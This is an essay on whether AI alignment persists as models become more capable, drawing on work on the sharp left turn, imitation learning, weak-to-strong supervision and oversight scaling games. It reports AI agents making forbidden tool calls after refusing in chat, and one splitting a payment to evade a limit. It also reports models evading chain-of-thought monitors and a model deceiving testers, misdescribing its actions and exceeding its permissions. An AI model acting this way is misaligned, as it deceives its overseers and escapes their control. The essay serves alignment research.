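Suppose the bookkeeping model learns a great deal about finance while still working for the same shop. It now sees options for using the shop's money that it couldn't see before. It has new concepts, such as the difference between avoiding tax lawfully and evading it, and the owner's instruction to report mistakes doesn't cover the cases in between. It understands its own position better, so it can tell which sets of books are tests. It may also have real chances to do harm, because an owner who trusts it will let it make payments. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*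 makes a similar point about AI that does novel research. Such an AI has to learn new facts and skills as it works, and the essay calls the resulting change in its capabilities "a source of dangerous distribution shifts".

A gain in capability can cause a distribution shift, but it isn't the same thing as one. Let $d_\pi$ be the distribution of situations a system meets when it follows the policy $\pi$. A gain in capability replaces $\pi$ with a new policy $\pi'$, and $d_{\pi'}$ will often differ from $d_\pi$ even if nobody has given the system a new job. But if the model just gets faster at adding up the same columns, it meets the same situations as before. And if it learns more about finance and then hides the same shop's mistakes, it is responding differently to the same accounts. The persistence claim, that a system's alignment stops holding as it grows more capable, covers both changes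 in the situations a system meets and changes in how it responds to the same situations.

### A shift the system makes itself

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes breaks progress into generating ideas, selecting the ones that work, and accumulating them so that new ideas build on old successes. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data from outside. They can do this because they can tell whether an idea makes sense, and they get better at judging this with practice.

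Byrnes calls the result a self-generated distribution shift. Most shifts an animal species faces come from outside, such as a colder climate. A few species cause their own, for instance by digging holes that slowly change the soil. Humans have changed their own environment far faster than any other species, with roughly the same brains they had 100,000 years ago.

He thinks evolution is a poor analogy for training an AI, so he imagines a demigod called Ev who designs humans. She gives them drives such as hunger, tests them in the Africa of 100,000 years ago, and comes back in 2025. Some people now take Ozempic because they dislike the hunger drive she gave them. She also gave people a taste for novelty so that they would explore the landscape, but some now stay indoors and explore video games. Ev stands for the programmers of a future AI, who may be just as surprised by what it does with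 the drives they install.

On this account, skills still work after the shift because generating, selecting and accumulating ideas works in any orderly universe. The scientific method, for example, worked for seventeenth-century physics and still works for biotechnology. Yudkowsky argued that motives get no comparable feedback. Developers also can't train a system for situations it hasn't yet created.

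When he wrote the essay, Byrnes thought that publicly available models did not combine all three ingredients to any significant degree. A model couldn't add what it worked out in one conversation to its permanent knowledge. He concluded that their good behaviour couldn't settle the dispute. That judgement may already be dated, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face accumulated ideas in a small way when they pooled their findings on a message board. His argument also makes the persistence claim hard to test, because defenders of the claim can dismiss any well-behaved model as not yet combining all three ingredients.

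### Safe and dangerous inputs

In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls a situation a dangerous input if it gives an AI a genuine option to go rogue and succeed, for example by escaping its developers' control. Other situations are safe inputs. Developers can train and test a system on safe inputs but not on dangerous ones, because they might not be able to undo a failure. They need good behaviour to carry over from safe inputs to dangerous ones on the first try, which Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes".

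Whether an input is safe depends on the system that receives it. A long conversation with a person is safe for a model that is bad at manipulation but may be dangerous for one that is very good at it. A model skilled at hacking may be dangerous to run on a computer with ordinary security. So as capability grows, more situations become dangerous and fewer are safe to test in. A situation can become dangerous without changing, because the system has learned what it could do there.

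Carlsmith distinguishes giving an AI new options from making it more capable. He compares giving a very nice person the chance to kill you and steal your money with giving that person the same chance after they take an intelligence-enhancing drug. He expects the second case to be less predictable, because greater capability may change an AI's psychology more deeply than new options would. Developers should therefore let a system become more capable only in settings where it has no dangerous options, and test it thoroughly before giving it any.

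Some first tries seem easy to get right. Suppose developers have trained an AI not to press a button that would give it more computing power, which would help with almost any task. They have never tested it with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. But they can leave fans of several other teams out of training and check how it behaves with each group. If it never presses the button with any of them, it probably won't with Dolphins fans either.

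Carlsmith admits that the move from safe to dangerous inputs may be unlike any shift that developers can study safely. For example, someone who has never had power can pass every test that doesn't involve power without showing how they would use it. Developers could give an AI a fake chance to go rogue, but a capable system may see that it is fake. Carlsmith also assumes that the AI isn't deliberately misleading its developers about how it will behave, and he treats such deception as a separate and probably harder problem.

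But alignment may not have to survive every possible gain in capability. In his follow-up, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith requires only that an AI behave safely on the dangerous inputs it actually receives. Suppose an AI could become vastly more intelligent by escaping and rewriting itself. It would still have only its present abilities when it decided whether to escape. If it refused, the more intelligent system would never exist, so nobody would need to know how that system would have behaved.

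### When mistakes lead to new situations

The closest case with a worked-out mathematical theory is imitation learning, where a learner trains to copy an expert's actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that the learner's actions affect the situations it meets later. For example, a learner that drifts toward the edge of the road while driving sees a view that may never appear in recordings of a good driver.

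Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step in situations the expert encounters. If it stays in those situations for $T$ steps, it makes $T\varepsilon$ mistakes on average. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $T=100$, that is 0.1.

Now suppose that a single mistake takes the learner somewhere it knows nothing about, so that it gets every later step wrong. If the first mistake comes at step $t$, there are $T-t+1$ mistakes in all. We get the expected number by weighting each possibility by its probability, as in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020):

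$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}\le T^2\varepsilon$$

For an error rate of 0.001, the formulas give these expected numbers of mistakes:

| Steps | Situations stay familiar | Learner never recovers | Bound, $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

With ten times as many steps, the first figure is ten times larger and the bound is a hundred times larger. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of $T$.

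In a method called DAgger, Ross and colleagues let the learner act, ask an expert what to do in the situations the learner reached, add these answers to the training data and train again. Suppose the learner's error rate in its own situations is $\varepsilon$, and each mistake adds at most $u$ to the total cost. The extra cost over $T$ steps is then at most $uT\varepsilon$, a bound that grows in proportion to $T$. If $u$ is 3 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the bound is 0.3 over 100 steps. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

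Even a learner that sees only recordings can avoid the quadratic growth. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied learners that apply the same rule at every step and train with log loss, which penalises a learner for giving a low probability to the expert's actual choice. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, their bound grows only in proportion to $T$. If the total reward at stake also stays fixed, the bound doesn't grow with $T$. In a walking simulation and an Atari game, learners did no worse on longer tasks. Simplified experiments with language generation gave similar but less clear-cut results. But the theory mainly covers learners that can represent the expert's rule exactly, and quadratic growth can return if the expert acts partly at random.

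A capable AI resembles the imitation learner in that its behaviour helps determine which situations it meets next, so behaving well in its old situations doesn't guarantee that it will behave well in the ones it creates. But an imitation learner leaves familiar situations by making mistakes, so a perfect one would never leave them. Byrnes's AI leaves them by inventing things successfully, so making fewer errors could make the shift happen sooner, perhaps on the first day.

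Imitation learning also assumes an expert whose choices define success in every situation, but nobody is an expert on what an AI should do with an option that no person has had. In imitation learning, the learner's policy stays fixed while it acts, whereas a gain in capability changes the policy. Because the error bound applies to any kind of mistake, it gives no reason to expect an AI's honesty to fail before its arithmetic.

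### From chat models to agents

An agent is a language model connected to software, called a scaffold, that gives it information and carries out its commands. Tools give a chat model new options without changing its weights, so adding them resembles the easier of Carlsmith's two cases.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and in versions with tools. A program checked the tool calls for forbidden actions, such as requesting protected patient data or writing "skip_approval" where an approval number belonged. Among the requests a model had refused in chat, the researchers counted how many led to an unsafe call under ordinary prompting with tools.

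| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after refusing in chat | With neutral instructions | With safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

The third column also includes a set of instructions that encouraged tool use. Safety reminders helped every model, but none reached zero, and the gap was not clearly related to model size. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the model used a tool on only 11 per cent of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

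Gupta and colleagues also subtracted each model's average internal activity on benign chat requests from its average on harmful ones, which gave a direction associated with refusal. When the models had tools, activity along this direction fell in four of the five, and in all five, lower activity predicted unsafe tool calls. Since the direction comes from comparing harmful with benign requests, the models may have recognised the harm less clearly. If so, the failure was partly one of understanding. Restoring the activity to its chat level prevented only some of the unsafe calls, and did so mostly by making the models stop using tools.

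Unlike the chat versions, the versions with tools named particular tools, so the wording may explain some of the gap. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) kept the prompts and rules the same with and without tools in a simulated bank with a limit on each transfer (*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*). They tested two older open models, one of which never broke the rules in text but often did once it could move money, in one case by splitting a payment in two. In text it had no means of making the payment, so it gave up little by refusing.

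*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) describes models that refuse in words while making the forbidden tool call. The difference between chat and action isn't limited to refusals. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks, and found strikingly different values in the two formats.

In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give four reasons to expect such differences. Agents receive different inputs, can take different actions, interact with their surroundings over many steps, and process information differently because the scaffold provides memory and prompts them to plan. For example, a questionnaire might tell a model that its developers will replace it tomorrow and that it could copy itself, then ask whether it will. An agent in the same position would have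 to infer this from lunch plans, a fire safety policy and an email about the new model.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think alignment training has the same weakness, because it mostly compares short answers given in response to short prompts. They cite an experiment in which standard RLHF made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. Training a model as an agent should help, but the model might still behave badly in a scaffold its developers never used. They call the evidence preliminary.

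These results fit the reach claim better than the persistence claim, since the models' weights didn't change. They also fit the acquisition claim if training only ever taught the models to refuse in words. People also show a gap between the values they profess and how they act. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that both people and language models showed only limited agreement between the values they declared and the ones they acted on in scenarios.

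### Small steps and people in the loop

One reply to Byrnes, already on Kumar's list, is that progress will come in small steps that developers can test one at a time. A commenter on Byrnes's essay cited Toby Ord's estimate that the computing needed for initial training grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. If so, a 10 per cent improvement in accuracy takes nearly seven times as much computing ($1.1^{20}\approx 6.7$), and large jumps are unlikely without better algorithms.

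Byrnes answered that people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without bigger brains, and that an AI able to learn for itself could similarly improve without more computing power. He expects this improvement to take longer than a single training run, but he also expects people to waste the time.

Carlsmith makes the reply in terms of generations. If developers get one generation right, it can help them with the next, and no generation has to manage the whole leap to superintelligence. (Whether the same training method would work on each successor is a separate question.)

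Steady progress in skill can suddenly change what an AI is able to do. Suppose a cyberattack has ten stages, and an AI must succeed at each, with independent chances. Raising its success rate per stage from 70 to 90 per cent raises the chance that the whole attack works from about 3 to 35 per cent. Smaller gains per generation also mean that it takes more generations to reach a given level of capability. If each of twenty generations has an independent 99 per cent chance of behaving safely when it first meets dangerous inputs, the chance that all twenty do is about 82 per cent. Testing can improve these odds, but only to the extent that tests on safe inputs reveal what would go wrong on dangerous ones.

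Another reply is that people will stay involved. At present they do much of the selecting and accumulating of ideas, so they can give feedback when an AI discovers a new option. This is like DAgger, in which the expert gives advice about the situations the learner has actually reached. Byrnes doubts that this arrangement will last. Many people expect AI to make researchers ten times as productive or replace them, and he doesn't think either can happen while a person takes part in nearly every step.

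Supervising an AI as DAgger does would also require an expert who knows the right action, but an AI's work may become too complicated for people to judge. The learner would also have to be able to make mistakes safely. A kart can leave the track in a racing game without lasting damage, but an AI's mistake on a dangerous input might do lasting damage.

### Do skills face the same shift?

A system's skills, as well as its dispositions, can fail in new situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite evidence that language models become less reliable over long interactions, partly because they make more mistakes when their earlier responses contain errors. An imitation learner goes off course in much the same way. Byrnes had heard that models trained to reason on problems with known answers improved on new science problems but got slightly worse at poetry, which has no answer key.

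A scaffold can also make a model much more skilled. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young mention one that raised a model's success at a number puzzle from about 7 per cent to 74 per cent. This gain is hard to compare with the refusals that failed when models got tools, because the models and tasks were different. Gupta and colleagues' tests with tools also measured whether the models acted safely, not how well they did harmless work.

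There is, however, one reason to expect skills to hold up better than alignment when a system creates the shift itself. A model can teach itself advanced finance only if its arithmetic and reasoning keep working along the way, but it doesn't need to stay honest. If those skills break down, it makes little progress and stays closer to familiar problems. So the new situations a system reaches through its own ability will mostly be ones where its skills work, even if those skills are no more robust than its honesty in general. This doesn't apply when a hospital buys the model or a developer connects it to a payment system, because someone else has chosen the new situation and the model's skills may not be good enough for it.

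## Is a method that works on stronger models the same as values that hold within one model?

People use "alignment generalizing" to refer to two questions. One is whether a model's good values will last when it teaches itself finance or gains new tools. The other is whether the training that worked on that model will work again on a more capable one. The answers can differ, and they can change if the old model helps train the new one.

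### Three questions

Let $b$ be a base model, meaning a model before alignment training, and let $b^+$ be a more capable base model. Write $T(b,H)$ for the model people get when they apply an alignment method $T$ to $b$ using their own feedback $H$. Suppose $m=T(b,H)$ is aligned.

- The method question is whether $T(b^+,H)$ is aligned too.
- The persistence question is whether $m$ is still aligned after it has learned more or gained tools.
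- The succession question is whether $T(b^+,m)$ is aligned, where $m$ gives the feedback instead of people.

Any one of these answers can be yes while the others are no. For example, suppose accountants' ratings make every new bookkeeping model honest, however capable it is. But each model picks up bad habits from its clients within a month, and none can judge a more capable model's accounts well enough to train it. Then the method works on stronger models, but values don't last within one model, and models can't train more capable successors to be honest.

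Suppose one model stays honest while it learns all of corporate finance. The ratings that made it honest fail on a more capable base model because that model's accounts are too intricate for accountants to follow. The honest model can't follow them either, so when it tries to train the new model, it rewards mistakes it has missed. The first model's values have persisted, but the method that produced them doesn't work on the stronger model.

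Finally, suppose the ratings fail on the more capable model, but the old model can read the new accounts and, in its first week, trains an honest successor. The old model's values last long enough to pass on, but they don't persist, and by the end of the year it is hiding mistakes.

The technique claim is that alignment methods fail on stronger models, and the persistence claim is that values do not hold within one model. Carlsmith's hope that each generation of AI will help with the next depends on a handover from one generation to another. The handover could be called a method, since developers can repeat it, but it differs from developers rating each model themselves because an error in one model's values can affect every model after it.

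### The sharp left turn in three parts

In 2022 the alignment researcher Victoria Krakovna and colleagues tried to state Soares's "sharp left turn" more precisely by dividing it into three claims. The first is that an AI's capabilities will generalize to many domains that nobody optimized it for. The second is that alignment techniques that worked before will fail during this transition. The third is that people won't be able to prevent the transition or align the system through it, either because they don't notice in time or because they can't make progress fast enough once they do. Their version doesn't require skills in different domains to generalize all at once, or in a sudden jump.

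The claim about techniques is mostly about whether a method still works on stronger models. On this account, a technique suits earlier versions of AI but not the new one, because the new version gets its capability from something new or is qualitatively more capable.

However, some of the mechanisms that Krakovna and colleagues list for rapid gains happen inside one model, so they are relevant to persistence. A model with a memory might gather knowledge until it passes a critical point, after which alignment schemes that had seemed to work stop working. Or the right input might bring out skills the model already had, as a few worked examples in a prompt can do now. Nobody retrains the model in that case, so a technique that adjusts its weights can't be used to respond.

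Developers have to apply their method to each new model, so they can test the result before release. But if a model's values change while it is in use, developers will find out only if they keep testing it.

One of the researchers later compared the breakdown with a more widely shared account of AI risk, which depends on a weaker claim about techniques. That account requires only that some technique fail on the more powerful system, for example because a tool for looking inside models misses deceptive reasoning, and not that the techniques be fundamentally inadequate.

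### Does human feedback survive a capability advance?

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) expects most alignment methods to keep working as models get stronger. He thinks humanity's sudden progress had a cause that AI development lacks. For most of evolutionary history, nearly everything each generation learned was lost when it died. Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates a second over a 20-year generation, or about 1.2 billion updates. He estimates that even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of this learning, it advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI developers don't waste learning on that scale, so he expects no comparable leap.

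He still thinks AI could improve very quickly if AI systems did AI research. To judge how this would affect alignment methods, he compares eight alignment techniques with eleven recent capability advances, and expects no catastrophic interference in any of the 88 pairs. For example, developers could keep using their RLHF methods after adopting a better rule for dividing computing power between model size and training data. Adding text retrieval to a model might change which settings work best, but he expects ordinary engineering to handle that. His main exception is methods that depend on a model's internal structure, because different designs need different tools to inspect them.

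The advances Pope lists are mostly changes in how developers build or train a model. One commenter objected that Yudkowsky meant changes in what a model can do, such as becoming able to translate between English and French. The commenter accepted that new abilities hadn't so far conflicted with alignment techniques, but said the worry was about much larger future abilities that arrive almost together. Another commenter asked whether the training that stops a chatbot from offending its users would also stop a model that designs proteins from accidentally killing patients.

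Another reader suspected that present techniques still work on stronger models because they do so little, nudging systems that already come close to behaving well. This reader thought harder problems would need stronger techniques, which might also be more brittle. Someone else in the discussion said that nearly all the evidence they had seen suggested the opposite, because more capable systems are generally easier to work with.

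The objection about what changes seems right. If a developer adopts a more efficient way to adjust a model's weights and RLHF still works, we learn that the two are compatible. But RLHF faces a hard test only when the model does work its raters can't judge. Pope suggests picking an alignment technique and a capabilities advance at random and measuring whether the advance makes the technique less effective. This would test the claim about techniques much better if researchers instead chose advances that lead the model to do work its raters can't judge.

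Pope is more worried about AI systems that refine their own training data. He thinks models get their values largely from data and that strange feedback loops could move them away from human-compatible values, though he considers the risk manageable. The worry is about persistence if a model trains on its own data, and succession if the data are used to train the next model.

### Weak teachers and strong students

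People can't yet practise on models far more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the people. They trained it on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

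$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{weak-to-strong}-\text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling}-\text{weak}}$$

If the small model scores 60 per cent, the large model trained on its labels 70, and the large model trained on correct answers 80, the PGR is 0.5. It is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 if the student does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

The students nearly always beat their teachers. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2. This rose to nearly 80 per cent when training also encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. On chess puzzles, the share of the gap recovered was close to zero with the smallest teachers but could exceed 40 per cent when the teacher was nearly as large as the student.

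The method did worst at predicting which of several ChatGPT answers people would prefer, where it usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the performance gap. This result is the most relevant to alignment, because RLHF needs a reward model that makes such predictions. Burns and colleagues concluded that simple RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further improvements.

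A student can beat its teacher because its earlier training already gave it much of what it needs, and the labels only have to bring this out. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes. But Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold when people are the teachers. A future model may be very good at predicting what people will say, and could learn to give the answer a mistaken rater would give. The students had also been trained on human writing about many of the tasks, which won't be true of work that no person has ever done.

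Later work suggests that the size of the gap between teacher and student matters. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that PGR fell steadily in an image test as the teacher became weaker relative to the student. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error, and traces the main limitations to the weak teacher and the training objective. It advises against training the student for too long, because the student may fit the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues had seen this happen when the gap was large, with students improving at first and then getting worse before finishing one pass through the data.

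The basic experiment has hardly changed. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same three models and the same formula.

### From easy problems to hard ones

People may be able to judge easy cases reliably even if they can't judge hard ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, studied this situation using competition mathematics problems graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty. They trained reward models on solutions to problems at levels 1 to 3, then used them to score solutions at levels 4 and 5.

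When a model wrote many solutions to each problem, weighting its answers by a reward model's scores beat a simple majority vote, especially on hard problems. The researchers concluded that evaluators generalize from easy to hard problems better than generators do, much as Millidge supposed. They also used a reward model to train a model with 7 billion parameters, which then solved 34.0 per cent of the test problems. The previous best result by a comparable method was 33.0 per cent, and that method trained on all five levels.

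The overall score makes the second result look stronger than it is. During this reinforcement learning, the share of easy problems the model solved rose from 44.1 to 53.8 per cent, while the share of hard ones rose from 14.9 to 16.0 per cent. Nearly all the gain was therefore on the easy problems, the kind that people had labelled.

The comparison also understates how hard alignment could be. A level 5 problem has a definite answer and needs many of the same techniques as a level 3 problem. The hard cases in alignment may include decisions whose right answer is disputed, and cases where the model has a reason to mislead whoever is scoring it.

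### Scaling laws for oversight

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the succession question. It considers a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. To estimate how well this would work, Engels, Baek and colleagues had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting past it.

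They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard's chance of winning is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

If the Guard and the Houdini have equal ratings, each has an even chance of winning. If the Houdini is rated 400 points higher, the Guard's chance falls to about 9 per cent. But a model that is 400 points better in general isn't necessarily 400 points better at a particular game, so Engels and colleagues measured how skill in each role rose with a model's general rating, which is based on people's votes for chatbot answers.

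A chain works only if the Guard wins at every step. Smaller steps can improve the Guard's chance of winning each one, but the chain then needs more of them, as with successive generations of AI. The researchers looked for the best number of steps in each game when the final Houdini's general rating was 400 points above the first Guard's.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
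| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is barely better than chance, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The estimates generally fall further as the gap grows. More encouragingly, a rise in general ability helped the Guards more than the Houdinis in every game except Backdoor Code. Even there, stronger models were only better at writing a backdoor that worked, and no better at hiding it.

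These are estimates for simple games. Pairs of models played single games, and the researchers calculated the results for chains from the fitted ratings. The calculation also assumes that a Guard's win turns the stronger model into a trustworthy overseer. A Guard that spots a backdoor has caught one attempt at sabotage, but the model that wrote it may be just as willing to help the next model sabotage something. To understand succession, we mainly need to know whether that model's values would improve.

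### Why these experiments don't test persistence

All these experiments measure how well a form of supervision works on a stronger model or a harder task. None of them tests whether a model with a good disposition keeps it as it becomes more capable.

Most of these tasks don't measure dispositions. A student that recovers the whole gap on chess puzzles has learned to find good moves, but the task doesn't involve honesty. Some of the language tasks involve ethics, but a correct answer there mainly shows that the model can recognise right and wrong. The games in Engels and colleagues' study involve deception, but the Houdinis deceive because their prompts tell them to. The games therefore test whether a Guard can catch a deceptive model, not whether an honest model would become deceptive.

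To test whether a model's values persist, researchers could measure a bookkeeping model's honesty, train it in corporate finance, and measure its honesty again. The Gemma model that became more sycophantic while learning to find common divisors is a small example of this design. Researchers would also need a comparison model that got the same amount of training without the gain in skill, because Hunter and colleagues found that almost any further training can weaken good dispositions.

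To test succession, researchers would have an aligned model train a more capable base model, then measure the same dispositions in both. Burns and colleagues ran an experiment with this structure, which they call bootstrapping. A small model labelled data for a medium-sized one, which then labelled data for a larger one, and so on. This helped considerably on chess puzzles, only slightly on language tasks, and not at all on predicting people's preferences. Each model passed on answers, but the researchers did not check whether it also passed on values.

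Finding out whether a method works on stronger models also requires tests of dispositions. Anthropic found that a training method designed by AI agents still improved safety on a model 4.5 times larger, which is closer to such a test than any score on chess or mathematics. However, that is a fairly small increase in size, and people could still judge the behaviour being tested.

### Two cases from September 2026

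OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers in September 2026 and warned that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor. Models like Astra write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers use monitors, often other AI models, to search this text for signs of misbehaviour. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's model card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well this monitoring works compared with earlier models.

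OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of this class could evade the monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI had instructed the model to do so. The overview also reports that Astra was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

Monitoring, a safety method, worked less well on Astra than on its less capable predecessor, while Astra's measured behaviour was better. Someone could therefore argue either that "alignment" had generalized to Astra or that it hadn't. Monitoring checks a model's behaviour but doesn't produce good values, so Astra could be better aligned than its predecessor and still harder to check. But weaker monitoring makes it harder to know whether the good results reflect good values, since a chain of thought can reveal that a model behaved well only because it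 suspected a test.

A change in model design could weaken chain-of-thought monitoring further. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Several experts who spoke to Fortune for *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Although chain-of-thought monitoring reads ordinary text, it works only if the important reasoning appears in that text, so it depends on a model's design, as do the methods Pope made an exception for.

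The other case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) describes internal tests in which the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking back. But *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (Digital Trends) reports that it had become better at completing complex tasks.

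Capability rose and alignment fell between the two releases, but that doesn't show that one model's values changed, which is what the persistence claim is about. If OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 separately from the same kind of starting point, its training produced worse dispositions the second time, which bears on whether the method works on stronger models. If it continued to train the earlier Astra, the case is closer to persistence. Even then, the new training may have rewarded the bad behaviour directly, in which case the earlier values didn't fail just because the model became more capable.

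There is some reason to suspect the training. Digital Trends reports that GPT-6.1 had improved at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described how hard it is to balance this against staying within permitted limits. A model that learns to push through every obstacle may well try to get around a missing permission too.

The GPT-6.1 Astra case counts against one part of Krakovna and colleagues' breakdown, at least for a model at this level, because people noticed the problem and stopped the release. It doesn't yet show that the method has failed. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will keep the base model, look for the cause, and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. If this produces a model that stays within its limits,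 the method will have worked after the kind of repair Pope expected, although GPT-6.1 was a failure. But the training could also produce a model that is only better at describing its work convincingly, and OpenAI would need tests to distinguish the two.

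## Do trained values have a correct extension to new situations?

GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour counted as a failure because the model went past limits OpenAI had set on what it could do, but in many new situations nobody has set such limits.

Suppose the shop that uses the bookkeeping model starts buying from a supplier whose prices change every second, so each price is out of date by the time the model records it. The owner told the model to report every mistake, but she never considered prices like these, and nothing she has said or done settles whether an outdated price is a mistake. If the model doesn't report them, we can say its honesty failed to generalize only if there is a right answer about whether it should have. Measuring alignment as the share of situations in which a model acts acceptably also assumes that such answers exist, because we have to know what people would accept in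 each situation.

### Plus and quus

In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, the philosopher Saul Kripke raised a similar doubt about addition. Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she says 125. A sceptic replies that, given how she has always used the word "plus", she should have said 5. He claims that by "plus" she used to mean "quus":

$$x \text{ quus } y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x<57 \text{ and } y<57,\\ 5 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

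All her past sums fit both rules. She could answer that she always meant to put two heaps together and count them, but she has only ever counted small heaps, so the sceptic can invent a different meaning of "count" that fits those cases too. Her disposition to say 125 doesn't help either, because people are also disposed to make mistakes in long sums. A disposition shows what she will say, not what she should say given what she meant.

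The sceptic claims that even someone who knew everything about her past thoughts and behaviour would find no fact that made "plus" the right reading. In Kripke's solution, which he draws from Wittgenstein, other people say that she means addition if her answers agree with theirs, and correct her if they don't.

Like the past sums in Kripke's example, training examples fit more than one rule. A thousand honest reports fit the rule "report every mistake" and also the rule "report every mistake in prices that stay fixed long enough to record". Kripke's sceptic doubts that there is a right answer about how to continue in a new case. This differs from underspecification, where training could produce several models that agree on familiar data. For example, developers know what a pixelated photograph shows and only doubt whether a given model will recognise it.

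Carlsmith criticises pessimists who argue that machine learning can't generalize well because too many functions fit the data. He points out that models often do. This is a good reply to doubts about which function a model will learn, but it doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic, because saying that a model generalized well assumes that there is a right answer.

The sceptic causes no trouble in arithmetic, because everyone who has learned to add says 125. But people who have learned the same moral words sometimes hesitate or disagree. Carlsmith gives the example of using pigs in medical experiments in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, where even people who start from the same values might refine and extend them differently and reach opposite conclusions.

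### Goals that a better model leaves behind

Learning more about the world can also leave a system unable to apply its goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an agent's model of what the world contains and how it changes. Suppose an agent knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The agent now has a better model of the world, but its goal no longer defines how to score the states in that model.

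Designers could avoid such crises by defining the agent's goal in terms of what it senses, such as a reward signal, because its possible sensations stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world itself. A reward signal is only a proxy for what they care about, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

He proposes translating the goal instead. Let $O_0$ be the old ontology and $O_1$ the new one, and let the utility function $U$ give each state of $O_0$ a score. A map $\phi$ gives, for each new state $s$, the probability that it corresponds to each old state $s'$. The new score is then

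$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_{s'\in O_0}\phi(s'\mid s)\,U(s').$$

De Blanc chooses $\phi$ and a second map in the other direction so that the two models' predictions match as closely as possible.

In his example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five. The best translation his program found in ten runs matched the old ends with the new ends and divided the new middle place almost evenly between the two old inner places. The agent therefore still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

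But suppose the programmer had wanted the agent to stand in the third of the four places. The same translation then gives these scores:

| Place, counting from the left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
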